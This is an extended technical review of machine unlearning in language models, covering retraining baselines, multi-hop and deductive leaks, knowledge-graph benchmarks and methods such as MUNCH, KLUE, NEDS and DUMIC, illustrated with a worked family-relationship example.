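| Football team's website | Wyatt's father is Xavier, and Wyatt was born in Oregon |

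The blog post states the target fact, the news story repeats it in reverse, and the other two documents together imply it. The next table shows what happens if the developer deletes some of them and retrains, assuming that the new model learns exactly the facts stated in its remaining documents. The last two columns use Wu and colleagues' measures of deep unlearning. The target remains deducible until recall reaches 100%.

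| Deleted documents | How someone could still get the target | Recall | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | From the news story, or by deduction | 33% | 100% |
| Blog post and news story | By deduction from the marriage and Xavier's fatherhood | 67% | 100% |
| Blog post, news story and wedding announcement | Only by guessing | 100% | 67% |
| All four | Only by guessing | 100% | 0% |

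Each retrained model is a perfect reference for its own forget set, with ε = 0. But the model retrained without the blog post and the news story fails the test of deep unlearning, because it retains the facts about the marriage and the fatherhood. A method could pass that test by also removing the marriage, but the result would no longer match the retrained model, which was trained on the wedding announcement. No method can meet both standards here unless the forget set also includes one of the two supporting documents.

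In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, models usually failed to combine two separately learned facts unless they wrote out their reasoning. The retrained model might therefore answer "I don't know" when asked directly but name Wyatt when it reasons step by step, or it might give both facts to a user who then makes the deduction.

Some research on connected facts uses both standards without resolving the conflict between them. Shah and colleagues require an unlearned model to be indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set, and also to fail questions such as who wrote *The Shining*. But if the forget set is only a few questions and answers about Stephen King, the retraining data would still contain every review that names him as the author. The two requirements are compatible only if the forget set includes all of that text.

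Choi and colleagues also say that the model should behave as if it had never used the forget set. Yet they expect a model that has forgotten who runs Tesla to be unable to say where Tesla's chief executive was born. A retrained model could still learn the birthplace from an article saying that the head of Tesla was born in Pretoria. In their experiment, they would count that answer from the unlearned model as a failure, even if the retrained model gave it too.

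### Can training reveal what no document states?

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact that appears in none of its training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". The names stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts the city somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. The distance to a second known city usually narrows this to two points, and a third distance normally rules out one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer, and they added small errors to the distances.

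After about 5,000 examples for each place, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average without writing out any reasoning, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked which food is common in the city, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

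When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, it essentially failed. It had therefore probably worked out the cities during training rather than when it read the question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.

So a developer who deleted every document stating that City 50337 is Paris, but kept the distances, would get a reference model that often answers correctly. Camila's case is different because it has only two clues instead of 5,000, and they are scattered among millions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues found their models unreliable on more complex patterns, and thought models of the time were unlikely to make the harder inferences that matter for safety. Newer models are much better at combining facts without written reasoning, so that judgement may no longer hold.

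In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data with almost no text about knowledge useful for biological weapons, to see whether the models would lack that knowledge. Although they weren't studying unlearning, these models are real retrained references for a whole topic.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model used all the data. For the others, they had Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from 24,453 biology documents and used that list to filter the training data. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

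The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that scored each possible answer separately, to keep the model from comparing the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder test and showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

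The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic. This was over ten times as much training as models with existing safeguards added after training withstood.

These references evidently didn't rebuild the topic from the roughly 90% of documents that remained. That is encouraging, but there are good reasons not to expect the same for Camila. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filter probably took out most of the supporting documents along with many harmless ones. Many of the missing facts were also the results of particular experiments, such as which mutations appeared in a virus, and those are hard to infer from general biology. A family relationship is much easier to deduce. The models were also small, and larger ones might infer more.

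The filtered models did well on a separate set of 1,000 biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so they could use facts they had not learned in training. This supports Shumailov and colleagues' argument that users can supply missing knowledge through the prompt, even if the model never had it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false versions of the biology documents to the training data, much as a developer might replace a forgotten fact with a falsehood. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

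### Why TOFU hides the problem

TOFU makes it easy to train a reference model without the forget set, but leaves that model very little to infer the forgotten facts from, because the forget set contains every text that mentions the invented authors to be forgotten. In Camila's case, this would mean deleting the news story, the wedding announcement and the football website along with her blog post, without losing information about anyone else. Matching the reference is then almost the same as forgetting the fact, so TOFU can't show what happens when the two differ.

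Maini and colleagues chose this design to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They doubt that it makes sense to forget former presidents or pop stars, who appear in many documents, and they expect deletion requests mainly from people whom few documents mention. Even if they are right, a person who appears in only one article can have relatives and colleagues who appear in others.

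*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that even for TOFU's reference model, a considerable share of answers about authors it never saw contain correct information, including some that seem hard to guess. The paper suggests this happens because the authors to forget resemble the ones to keep. The names probably help too, since Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to base each name on the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth. For example, the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti suggests a connection with Kuwait.

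A model retrained without the data may make up a plausible answer when it hasn't learned the real one. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) shows this with the first question that the original model answered exactly as in its training data and the retrained model couldn't answer correctly. An unlearned model that replies "I don't know" to everything may therefore hide the facts well without matching the retrained model.

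To compare an unlearned model with the reference, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

If the wrong answers have an average length-adjusted probability of 0.1 and the correct one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means that the model gives the correct answer about the same probability as the average wrong answer.

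The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two models' ratios have different distributions. Zhang and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, but it shows only that the test found no clear difference. When a model has to forget two authors, the test has only 40 questions with which to detect a difference. It also compares the ratios as a group, so it can miss cases where the unlearned model remembers one fact and the reference model happens to guess another.

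### Removing data or removing knowledge

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that retraining is a poor standard if the aim is to stop a model from revealing something. Retraining removes the influence of chosen documents or images, but it can't target what a model infers from the remaining data.

One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

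In another example, a developer removes a person's data and retrains the model. A user then gives the model that person's address and some demographic details, and the model combines them with what it learned from similar people to infer her health.

A broader deletion could help with CommonCanvas, which still had pictures of Mickey Mouse, and in Camila's case, where the retrained model still had the news story because the developer deleted only the blog post. In the health example, though, there may be nothing about the person left to delete, and preventing the inference would mean removing data about other people. The model also has only a prediction about her, not her medical record. The prediction could be wrong, but a correct one might harm her as much as the record would.

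It is also hard to know how much to delete. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Removing every copyrighted image of him would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would delete far too much.

The best argument for using a retrained model as the reference is that nobody has to list the forbidden inferences. A test of deep unlearning needs a set of rules, or a judge and a threshold, and a multi-hop test needs a list of chains. With retraining, the developer chooses which documents to delete, and training determines what the model can still infer. Users can learn from the retrained model only what they could have learned if the deleted documents had never been in the training data. The standard therefore isolates what those documents contributed, much as Dwork proposed limiting only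 the extra risk from including a person's data.

This is an advantage, but somebody still has to decide which documents to delete, and each choice in Camila's case produces a different reference model. The right choice depends on what she wants, which the developer can't learn from the definition. If she objects only to the use of her blog post, retraining without the post does what she asked. If she wants to keep people from finding out who her child is, even deleting every document that states it may not be enough.

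### When nobody can produce the reference

Developers could spread the cost by collecting requests and retraining periodically, but Bogen and colleagues note that this could still mean retraining the same model many times. *Forget What Comes Next* points out that the largest models memorise more of their training data, so the models that cost the most to retrain also have the most memorised data to remove.

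Nearly all the computing power needed for a new reference model goes into retraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 high-end GPUs, and their classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

Filtering out a topic is also easier than finding every statement of one fact, which might appear in thousands of documents under different names and in different languages. Search tools will miss some of these documents, and removing the ones they find also removes other information from the reference model's training data. If an unlearning method removed only the target fact, the resulting model would retain information that the reference model lacks, so strictly speaking the two would not match.

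*Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that looks facts up in a memory outside its weights, so a developer can delete them without retraining. On TOFU, deleting the relevant entries made the model statistically indistinguishable from the retrained reference on the forgotten questions, and it kept its other abilities. The method doesn't help with models that already store their facts in their weights. And if Camila's marriage and Xavier's fatherhood were separate entries, the developer would still have to decide whether to delete one of them.

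## How are knowledge graphs turned into tests of forgetting, and can the tests be trusted?

Researchers turn a knowledge graph into a test by following its links from one fact to the next and writing a question for each path. If they rule out guessing, the test can show that a model still reveals a fact, but not that the fact is gone, because no graph contains all the information stored in a model.

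### Building a graph from the model's own answers

Shah and colleagues build their graph by questioning the model before unlearning. If the model is to forget Stephen King, for example, they first ask it about his work, his connections to other people, controversies and lesser-known facts. A language model turns the answers into triples such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). The researchers then ask about *The Shining* and the other names that came up, and repeat this with each new set of answers.

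The graph would soon become enormous, so each round adds fewer new entities than the last, by a fixed factor α. If the first round adds b entities, the total after d rounds is

b · (1 − α^d) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8, the graphs for the famous people in the RWKU benchmark averaged 57.6 entities after one round, 103.7 after two and 140.5 after three. Building each graph took between 228 and 1,942 model calls.

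The researchers also use the model under test to clean up the graph. They ask it whether "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King" are the same person, so that they can merge the two entries. They then have it rate how relevant each fact is to King, which helps them decide which facts should be forgotten along with him. The model's answers therefore affect what the request to forget King includes, which people find hard to decide.

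Finally, the researchers turn paths through the graph into questions with one, two or three hops:

- Who wrote *The Shining*?
- Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?
- Who wrote the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel?

They use a question only if the model could answer it before unlearning.

The answer to all three is Stephen King. These chains end at the forgotten entity, whereas most of Choi and colleagues' chains could pass through a forgotten fact and end somewhere else. The last step is the target fact itself, with the book described instead of named, so the questions are closer to equivalents than to consequences, which makes the results easier to interpret. (One published three-hop example is different. It asks whom the author married, so it passes through King.)

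### More hops, more leaks

The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as the percentage of questions it answered correctly. The last two columns cover facts the model should have kept, one or two steps away from the forgotten ones.

| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | One step away | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
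| Average of 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| Logit difference | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| In-context unlearning | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 | 52.5 |
| Task vector | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 77.2 | 81.7 |

(Logit difference trains a second model on the forget set and subtracts its predictions from the main model's.)

Accuracy rose with every extra hop for all 12 methods. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, since it should lower accuracy most on longer questions. When the researchers replaced the names in the middle of two-hop questions with aliases, average accuracy rose by another 2.4 points, to 29.4%.

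The original model scored 84.1% on three-hop questions, which is puzzling because the researchers say they used only questions it could answer. If the figures include some questions it got wrong, the leak is larger than it looks, because the unlearned models' 33.9% would be about 40% of what the original model could do.

The methods also damaged facts near the target, and the damage was worse one step away than two. In-context unlearning did the most damage one step away. It changes no weights, so the model probably still had those facts but did not output them.

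The methods ranked in much the same order on the new questions as on RWKU's own, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for forgetting. A developer choosing between methods would therefore make a similar choice with either test, but might badly underestimate how much the chosen method leaks.

### Graphs from databases and documents

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses two public graphs instead. Wikidata supplied facts about people, films, organisations and places, and ConceptNet supplied everyday associations, such as what an object is used for. The benchmark covers 212 entities and has 1,614 questions about facts to forget. A target fact can have a direct question, two paraphrases, a reversed question, two two-hop questions and one three-hop question. Only the direct questions appear in the unlearning training.

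GONE's chains run through the target fact to a consequence. If a model must forget who directed a film, for example, a question may ask for the director's country of citizenship, or that country's capital. GONE therefore assumes that the model should forget the consequences too, which is open to dispute. All 16 of its chain patterns end in a country, a capital or a language, so a model can often guess the answer.

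Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, built graphs from the texts themselves. Their system, LUCID, extracts triples from the forget set and the retain set of MUSE, a benchmark of books and news. It then deletes every triple that appears in both sets, which removed 31.7% of the facts in the news articles to forget and 33.7% of those in the books. A language model writes roughly four questions for each remaining triple.

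MUSE's own 100 questions covered only 7.1% of the facts in the books and 0.8% of those in the news. Of the 2,922 book facts they covered, 2,449 were also in the texts to keep, so most of the book test checked whether the model had lost facts it was meant to keep.

Shared facts make unlearning look less effective than it is. Before Jiang and colleagues removed these facts, a model unlearned with a task vector appeared to remember the answers to 18,166 of 126,224 news questions (14.4%). Afterwards, it appeared to remember the answers to 4,853 of 69,609 (7.0%).

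The table compares these tests with the one that Wei and colleagues used for deductions.

| Test | Source of the graph | Direction of the questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | The model's answers before unlearning | Towards the forgotten entity | Percentage correct |
| Dahal and colleagues | Wikidata and ConceptNet | Onwards from the target fact, and in reverse | Word overlap with the correct answer |
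| Jiang and colleagues | The forget and retain texts | Single facts | Word overlap, or agreement in meaning |
| Wei and colleagues | YAGO3-10, limited to facts the model accepts | Back from the target to its supporting facts | A stronger model's judgement |

### How scoring changes the result

GONE's main score is 1 minus the average ROUGE-L recall, so a model that repeats none of the correct answer scores 1. Like Shah and colleagues, the researchers kept only questions that the original models could answer, yet Mistral-7B scored 0.582 on the multi-hop questions before any unlearning. A later score of 0.778 therefore doesn't mean that the model lost 78% of what it knew. A fairer measure is the share of the original overlap that disappeared:

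(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The last column of this table applies that formula to two of the results.

| Model and method | Question | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, gradient ascent | Direct | 0.253 | 0.985 | 98% |
| | Multi-hop | 0.582 | 0.778 | 47% |
| | Reversed | 0.364 | 0.322 | −7% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | Direct | 0.074 | 0.635 | 61% |
| | Multi-hop | 0.112 | 0.406 | 33% |
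| | Reversed | 0.096 | 0.209 | 13% |

The correction makes the leaks look larger. Mistral lost almost all its direct answers but less than half its multi-hop ones, and it got slightly better at reversed questions.

Overlap is a poor measure of knowledge in other ways. Llama's score on the facts it should have kept rose from 0.728 to 0.938 after NPO. NPO is unlikely to have taught it those facts, so its phrasing probably changed. With NEDS, the unlearning method that accompanies GONE, Llama scored a perfect 1.000 for forgetting on direct questions, but it still gave the correct answers an average per-token probability of 0.786, down from 0.943. The model might still never write a whole answer, but the perfect score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

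Qian and colleagues use a language model to mark answers because word overlap would miss some correct ones, such as "soccer" where the answer key has "association football". Jiang and colleagues checked one set of answers both for matching meaning and, more strictly, for matching words. They found five to six times as many remembered news facts when they matched meaning.

A large count of remembered facts can also mislead, because a test with more questions can reveal more of them. Jiang and colleagues report that, by the strict measure, LUCID revealed 142 times as many remembered facts as MUSE in the original news model. But LUCID has almost 700 times as many questions, and the model answered only 6.7% of them correctly, compared with 33% of MUSE's.

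Multiple-choice questions create a different problem because the correct answer is on the page. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, searched for a string of text that would make an unlearned model reveal what it knew about biological weapons. With this string in front of each question, accuracy was 53.9% when they looked at which letter the model favoured, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The string itself may have supplied some of the answers. Its 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry roughly 1,500 bits:

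100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500

Specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

Some questions also reveal the answers to others. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model that predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did significantly better on questions about authors it had never encountered.

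### Facts missing from the graph

Public databases leave out many facts that language models have learned. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a graph of about 1.6 million entities drawn from a language model. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, and most of those appeared only once in the graph. Some of the missing entities may be hallucinations, but a test built from Wikidata would leave out the real ones. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues had already estimated in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata, with 90% of them correct.

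*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains that databases like Wikidata follow the open-world assumption, which means that a statement missing from the database may still be true. If Wikidata shows no path from a retained fact to the target, this is therefore weak evidence that nobody could infer the target from that fact.

Prompting the model for facts avoids this dependence on a database, but it doesn't draw out everything the model knows. Shah and colleagues' graphs covered 78% of RWKU's questions and 66% of TOFU's, even counting partial matches. The TOFU figure is more informative, because the model could only have learned about TOFU's fictitious authors from TOFU itself. Some of the missing questions may be hard to express as triples.

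*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measures how many facts a model stores but can't readily recall. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't reliably recall a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning. With reasoning, such models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap in three models. Correct answers could be identified better from the models' internal states than from their outputs, by 40% on average.

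Keeping only the questions that the original model could answer may therefore remove from the test facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall, even though a different prompt could still bring them out. Facts about little-known people are the most likely to be removed, and those people are also likely to ask for deletion. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that drawing out obscure knowledge is their main difficulty.

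Facts extracted from documents also contain errors. When Jiang and colleagues checked LUCID's triples by hand, only 76% of those from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate. The answers to the questions were more reliable, agreeing with the text 91% of the time for the news and 84% for the books, because the model that wrote the questions also had the original passage.

### When a fact to keep is also a clue

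A test of forgetting needs some facts that the model should keep, but facts close to the target may also be evidence for it. In Camila's case, the facts that she is married to Xavier and that he is Wyatt's father are both one step from the target. A developer who removes either fact to block the deduction loses marks for collateral loss, while one who leaves both gets full marks.

GONE mostly avoids this by choosing distant facts. The answer to a retained question must be more than three steps from the forgotten answer in the graph, and the two relations must belong to different families. For example, a model that forgets Einstein's Nobel Prize might have to remember his connection with Germany. Such facts are poor clues, but they are also the least likely to be damaged, judging by how the losses measured by Shah and colleagues shrank with distance. A model can therefore get a high retention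 score on GONE even if facts close to the target are heavily damaged.

Keeping forget and retain questions separate can also make a method look better than it is. *BLUR* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks draw the two sets from very different subjects, and that combining one question from each in a single prompt makes unlearned models fail.

LUCID's rule follows the retrained-reference standard, so it suits requests to delete data but not cases where a fact must stay secret. LUCID removes the target from the test if the news story about Camila's family is in the retain set and states the target in the same form as her blog post. If the story states it only in reverse or in different terms, the exact match fails and the target stays in the test.

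### What a pass means

A test that finds a leak is informative if the model had to produce the answer itself and a model without the fact couldn't easily have guessed it. The best comparison is a model retrained without the fact, but invented facts or a model trained before the event can serve the same purpose. Even without such a comparison, if a model names an obscure person's child in several independent chains, its answers are hard to explain as lucky guesses.

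Finding no leak is much weaker evidence than finding one. Feng and colleagues make this point about tests for memorised text, where a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present but a negative one is inconclusive. Qian and colleagues recovered many answers that Llama seemed to have forgotten after gradient ascent. Sampling the model's answers at random, instead of taking the most likely one, recovered 42.4% of the forgotten direct answers and 56.3% of the multi-hop ones. Storing the model's weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, recovered 85.7% and 88.5%. Some of the sampled answers may be lucky guesses, but the second result is harder to explain by luck.

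The number of questions matters too. Suppose a tester draws 100 facts at random from the 27,254 that LUCID extracted from the books, and the model reveals none of them. If it would in fact reveal 3% of them, the chance of this happening is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The tester could therefore be about 95% confident that the model reveals fewer than 3% of the facts, which could still mean about 800 leaks. That estimate applies only to facts in the graph and to the wording and settings the tester used.

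## Can a model be made to forget consistently, and what does it cost?

Several methods make a model forget more consistently than ordinary unlearning, but all of them either leave ways to recover the fact or damage other knowledge. Most address the target fact's equivalents and consequences. Only DUMIC, from September 2026, also removes supporting facts from which someone could deduce the target.

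### Refusing when any step looks forgotten

Choi and colleagues proposed MUNCH, which adds a check on top of a model that has already been through unlearning. For the question "Where was Camila Flores's child born?", the check has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the question into "Who is Camila Flores's child?" and "Where was that person born?"
2. The original model, saved from before the unlearning, answers both, with "Wyatt Ross" and "Oregon".
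3. The unlearned model scores how unlikely each answer is, as −log P(answer).
4. If any score is above a threshold, the system declines to answer. Otherwise it gives the last answer.

Suppose the unlearned model gives "Wyatt Ross" a probability of 0.001 and "Oregon" a probability of 0.6. The scores are then 6.9 and 0.5, so with a threshold of 3 the system refuses. Choi and colleagues set the threshold by comparing scores for facts to forget with scores for a sample of facts to keep.

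With NPO on Llama, MUNCH cut accuracy on chains through forgotten facts from 90.0% to 7.4%. Accuracy on chains of retained facts fell from 95.4% to 86.2%. On Phi, accuracy on retained chains fell more, from 90.2% to 76.8%.

Little of this improvement can come from real forgetting, since Llama still ranked the right answer first for two thirds of the direct questions. MUNCH only requires a forgotten fact to look less likely than usual. It also keeps a list of the target facts and can skip the scoring when it finds a close match. Choi and colleagues tried a similar system, adapted from MeLLo, that had such a list but no unlearned model. It cut Llama's accuracy on the forget chains to 17.5% and kept 84.8% on the others, so a filter alone achieves most of the effect.

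A company that used MUNCH to honour Camila's request would have to keep running the model that contains her data and store a list of the facts she wanted deleted. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't erase multi-hop knowledge from the weights. It also doesn't stop a user from deducing a forgotten fact by asking who Camila's husband is and then who Xavier's child is, because neither question involves a forgotten fact.

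### Choosing which neurons to change

KLUE, from Yang and colleagues, changes only the weights of neurons closely tied to the target fact. It is meant to prevent shortcut unlearning, in which a model learns to avoid an answer regardless of the question.

To find the right neurons, KLUE multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to that answer. Some neurons make "United States" more likely after almost any question and have nothing to do with Tom Cruise. KLUE therefore pairs the same answer with five randomly chosen questions and calculates

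score = contribution to the real question − 10 × average contribution to the random questions

Suppose one neuron contributes 0.8 to the question about Cruise's citizenship and 0.02 on average to the random questions, while another contributes 0.9 and 0.08. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.1, so KLUE ranks the first neuron higher even though it contributes less to the citizenship question. KLUE then applies gradient ascent and retain training to the highest-scoring 5% of neurons in the feed-forward layers. In each round of training, it skips facts that the model has already forgotten.

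On Gemma-2 2B, the unlearned model answered 74.7% of the questions that only share an answer with a target, compared with 66.5% after gradient ascent and retain training on all the weights. Without the subtraction, the multi-hop score fell from 58.2 to 51.2, almost to the 50 that means the method doesn't distinguish chains the model should forget from chains it should keep.

The benefit for chains depends on the model. KLUE scored 60.5 on the larger Gemma-2 9B, meaning accuracy was 21 points higher on the chains to keep than on the chains to forget. On Llama-3.2 3B it scored 54.0, almost the same as the 53.9 for ordinary gradient ascent with retain training. The Llama model still answered 45.8% of the paraphrased target questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. All the tests used facts about famous people, which a model may store differently from facts about somebody like Camila.

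PERMU, which Wang, Jing and colleagues proposed for paraphrases and other implicit forms of a fact, changes the answers it trains against rather than the neurons. It lowers the probability of all the tokens associated with the answer, not just those in the recorded wording. If the forget set gives Cruise's country as "United States", the model should also become less likely to write "America". This suits equivalents, because they share an answer with the target question. It is less suited to supporting facts, because the answers "Xavier Ross" and "pilot" have little to do with the name "Wyatt".

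### Holding the neighbouring facts in place

Dahal and colleagues designed NEDS to limit collateral loss around the target. They show mathematically that a change to how a model represents one prompt also shifts its representation of sufficiently similar prompts. NEDS counteracts this by choosing ten neighbouring facts, called anchors, from a knowledge graph and training the model to keep them while it forgets the target. It minimises

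NPO loss on the target + λ Σ wₙ · (−log P(aₙ | qₙ))

qₙ and aₙ are the question and answer for anchor n, wₙ is its weight, and λ sets how strongly the anchors count. The anchors are meant to limit how far the forgetting spreads.

On Mistral-7B, NEDS worked much as intended. NEDS and plain NPO both scored almost 1 for forgetting multi-hop answers, but NEDS scored 0.839 for retained facts, compared with 0.717 for NPO. But NEDS did worse than NPO on reversed questions, scoring 0.562 against 0.730.

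On Llama-3-8B, the results were reversed. NEDS raised the multi-hop forgetting score from NPO's 0.406 to 1.000, but lowered the score for retained facts from 0.938 to 0.698. It is odd that a term meant only to protect other facts strengthened the forgetting and weakened the protection. Each method had its own learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. The scores also rely on word overlap.

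More fundamentally, a neighbouring fact may also be a supporting fact. If Camila's marriage and Xavier's fatherhood are among the ten anchors, NEDS trains the model to keep the facts from which it can infer who her child is. A developer could exclude them, but would first have to know which neighbours support the target.

### Finding the supporting paths

Wang and colleagues built DUMIC (deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts) to find those neighbours and remove as few of them as possible. It only selects the forget set, and the developer then does the unlearning with an ordinary method such as NPO.

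DUMIC starts from the target's subject and collects names from the model's answers and, with a technique called the Jacobian lens, from its hidden states. For each name, it queries the model on whether a relation to the current entity exists and, if so, which one. It repeats this from every entity it reaches, up to a maximum path length. At the last step, it checks only whether the entity is related to the target's object, which avoids exploring many dead ends. The search averaged 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5-27B and 158 seconds on Gemma 4 31B.

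Many of the paths connect the two ends without supporting the target. For instance, Camila and Wyatt might both be linked to Salem, but so are thousands of other people. A second language model therefore checks whether the facts on each path, taken together, support the target. On Gemma, this filtering removed nearly half of the 2,632 candidate paths.

DUMIC then turns each remaining fact into a multiple-choice question with four answers and "Unknown". It discards facts the model hasn't learned and weights each of the others by the model's confidence in it. It then finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path from the subject to the object.

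### A small minimum cut

Suppose Camila and Xavier also have a daughter, Ivy. The target is that Wyatt is Camila's child, and the developer has already dealt with its reversed form. The model holds five supporting facts:

| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Camila's husband is Xavier | 0.9 |
| Camila's child is Ivy | 0.8 |
| Ivy's father is Xavier | 0.9 |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | 0.6 |
| Wyatt's sister is Ivy | 0.7 |

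Four paths lead from Camila to Wyatt. One goes through Xavier, one through Ivy, and two through both of them in either order. To break them all, the developer divides the four people into a group with Camila and a group with Wyatt, then removes every fact that links the groups. Only Xavier and Ivy can change sides, so there are four possibilities:

| In Camila's group | Facts to remove | Cost |
|---|---|---|
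| Camila | Her marriage, her child Ivy | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| Camila, Xavier | Her child Ivy, Ivy's father, Wyatt's father | 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.3 |
| Camila, Ivy | Her marriage, Ivy's father, Wyatt's sister | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.5 |
| Camila, Xavier, Ivy | Wyatt's father, Wyatt's sister | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |

The lowest-cost cut has a cost of 1.3 and makes the model forget Wyatt's father and sister. We can confirm that this is the minimum without going through the whole table. Every cut must remove at least one fact from the path through Xavier alone, where the lowest cost is 0.6, and at least one from the path through Ivy alone, where the lowest is 0.7. The two paths share no facts, so every cut has a cost of at least 1.3.

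With 30 people between Camila and Wyatt, there would be about a billion ways to divide them into two groups, but standard minimum-cut algorithms quickly find the best division without listing them all. This works because every deduction is a path between the same two entities. The general task, in which any collection of facts can support the target, is the hitting-set problem, which is much harder.

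The simplification has two drawbacks. First, some deductions don't form a path. Qian and colleagues include questions that combine a general rule with an individual case, and others that combine several conditions to reach a shared conclusion. A path search can't represent a general rule, because the rule isn't a link between two people. Second, the cut can remove too much. When DUMIC merges the verified paths into one network, the first half of one path may join the second half of another to form a route that doesn't support the target, and the cut breaks that route as well. Requiring it to break only the verified paths would, in general, bring back the hitting-set problem.

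### How much forgetting the cut achieves

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on the 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that had the most supporting paths. They compared it with removing only the target facts and with removing every supporting fact the search had found. The table shows the results for NPO with retain training.

| Model and facts removed | Size of forget set | Forgetting | Local knowledge | Reasoning |
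|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 4 31B, minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Gemma 4 31B, all support | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all support | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |

The forgetting score measures the supporting paths, not the target question. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise its score is the proportional drop in confidence in its weakest fact, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25. Local knowledge is the share of questions about other nearby facts that the model still answers the same way.

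On Qwen, the cut achieved 84% of the extra forgetting that came from removing all the support, with only 17% of the extra loss of local knowledge. On Gemma, it achieved only 32% of the extra forgetting, with 11% of the extra loss. This may be partly because DUMIC's search had found fewer paths on Gemma.

Gemma's near-perfect 0.999 is weaker evidence of successful forgetting than it looks, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong also breaks nearly every path. This one changed four fifths of its answers about nearby facts. With plain gradient ascent, removing all the support gave Gemma a perfect forgetting score but scores of zero for local knowledge and reasoning. Its general knowledge, measured by comparing the probabilities of possible answers, hardly fell, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers while keeping much of what it knew.

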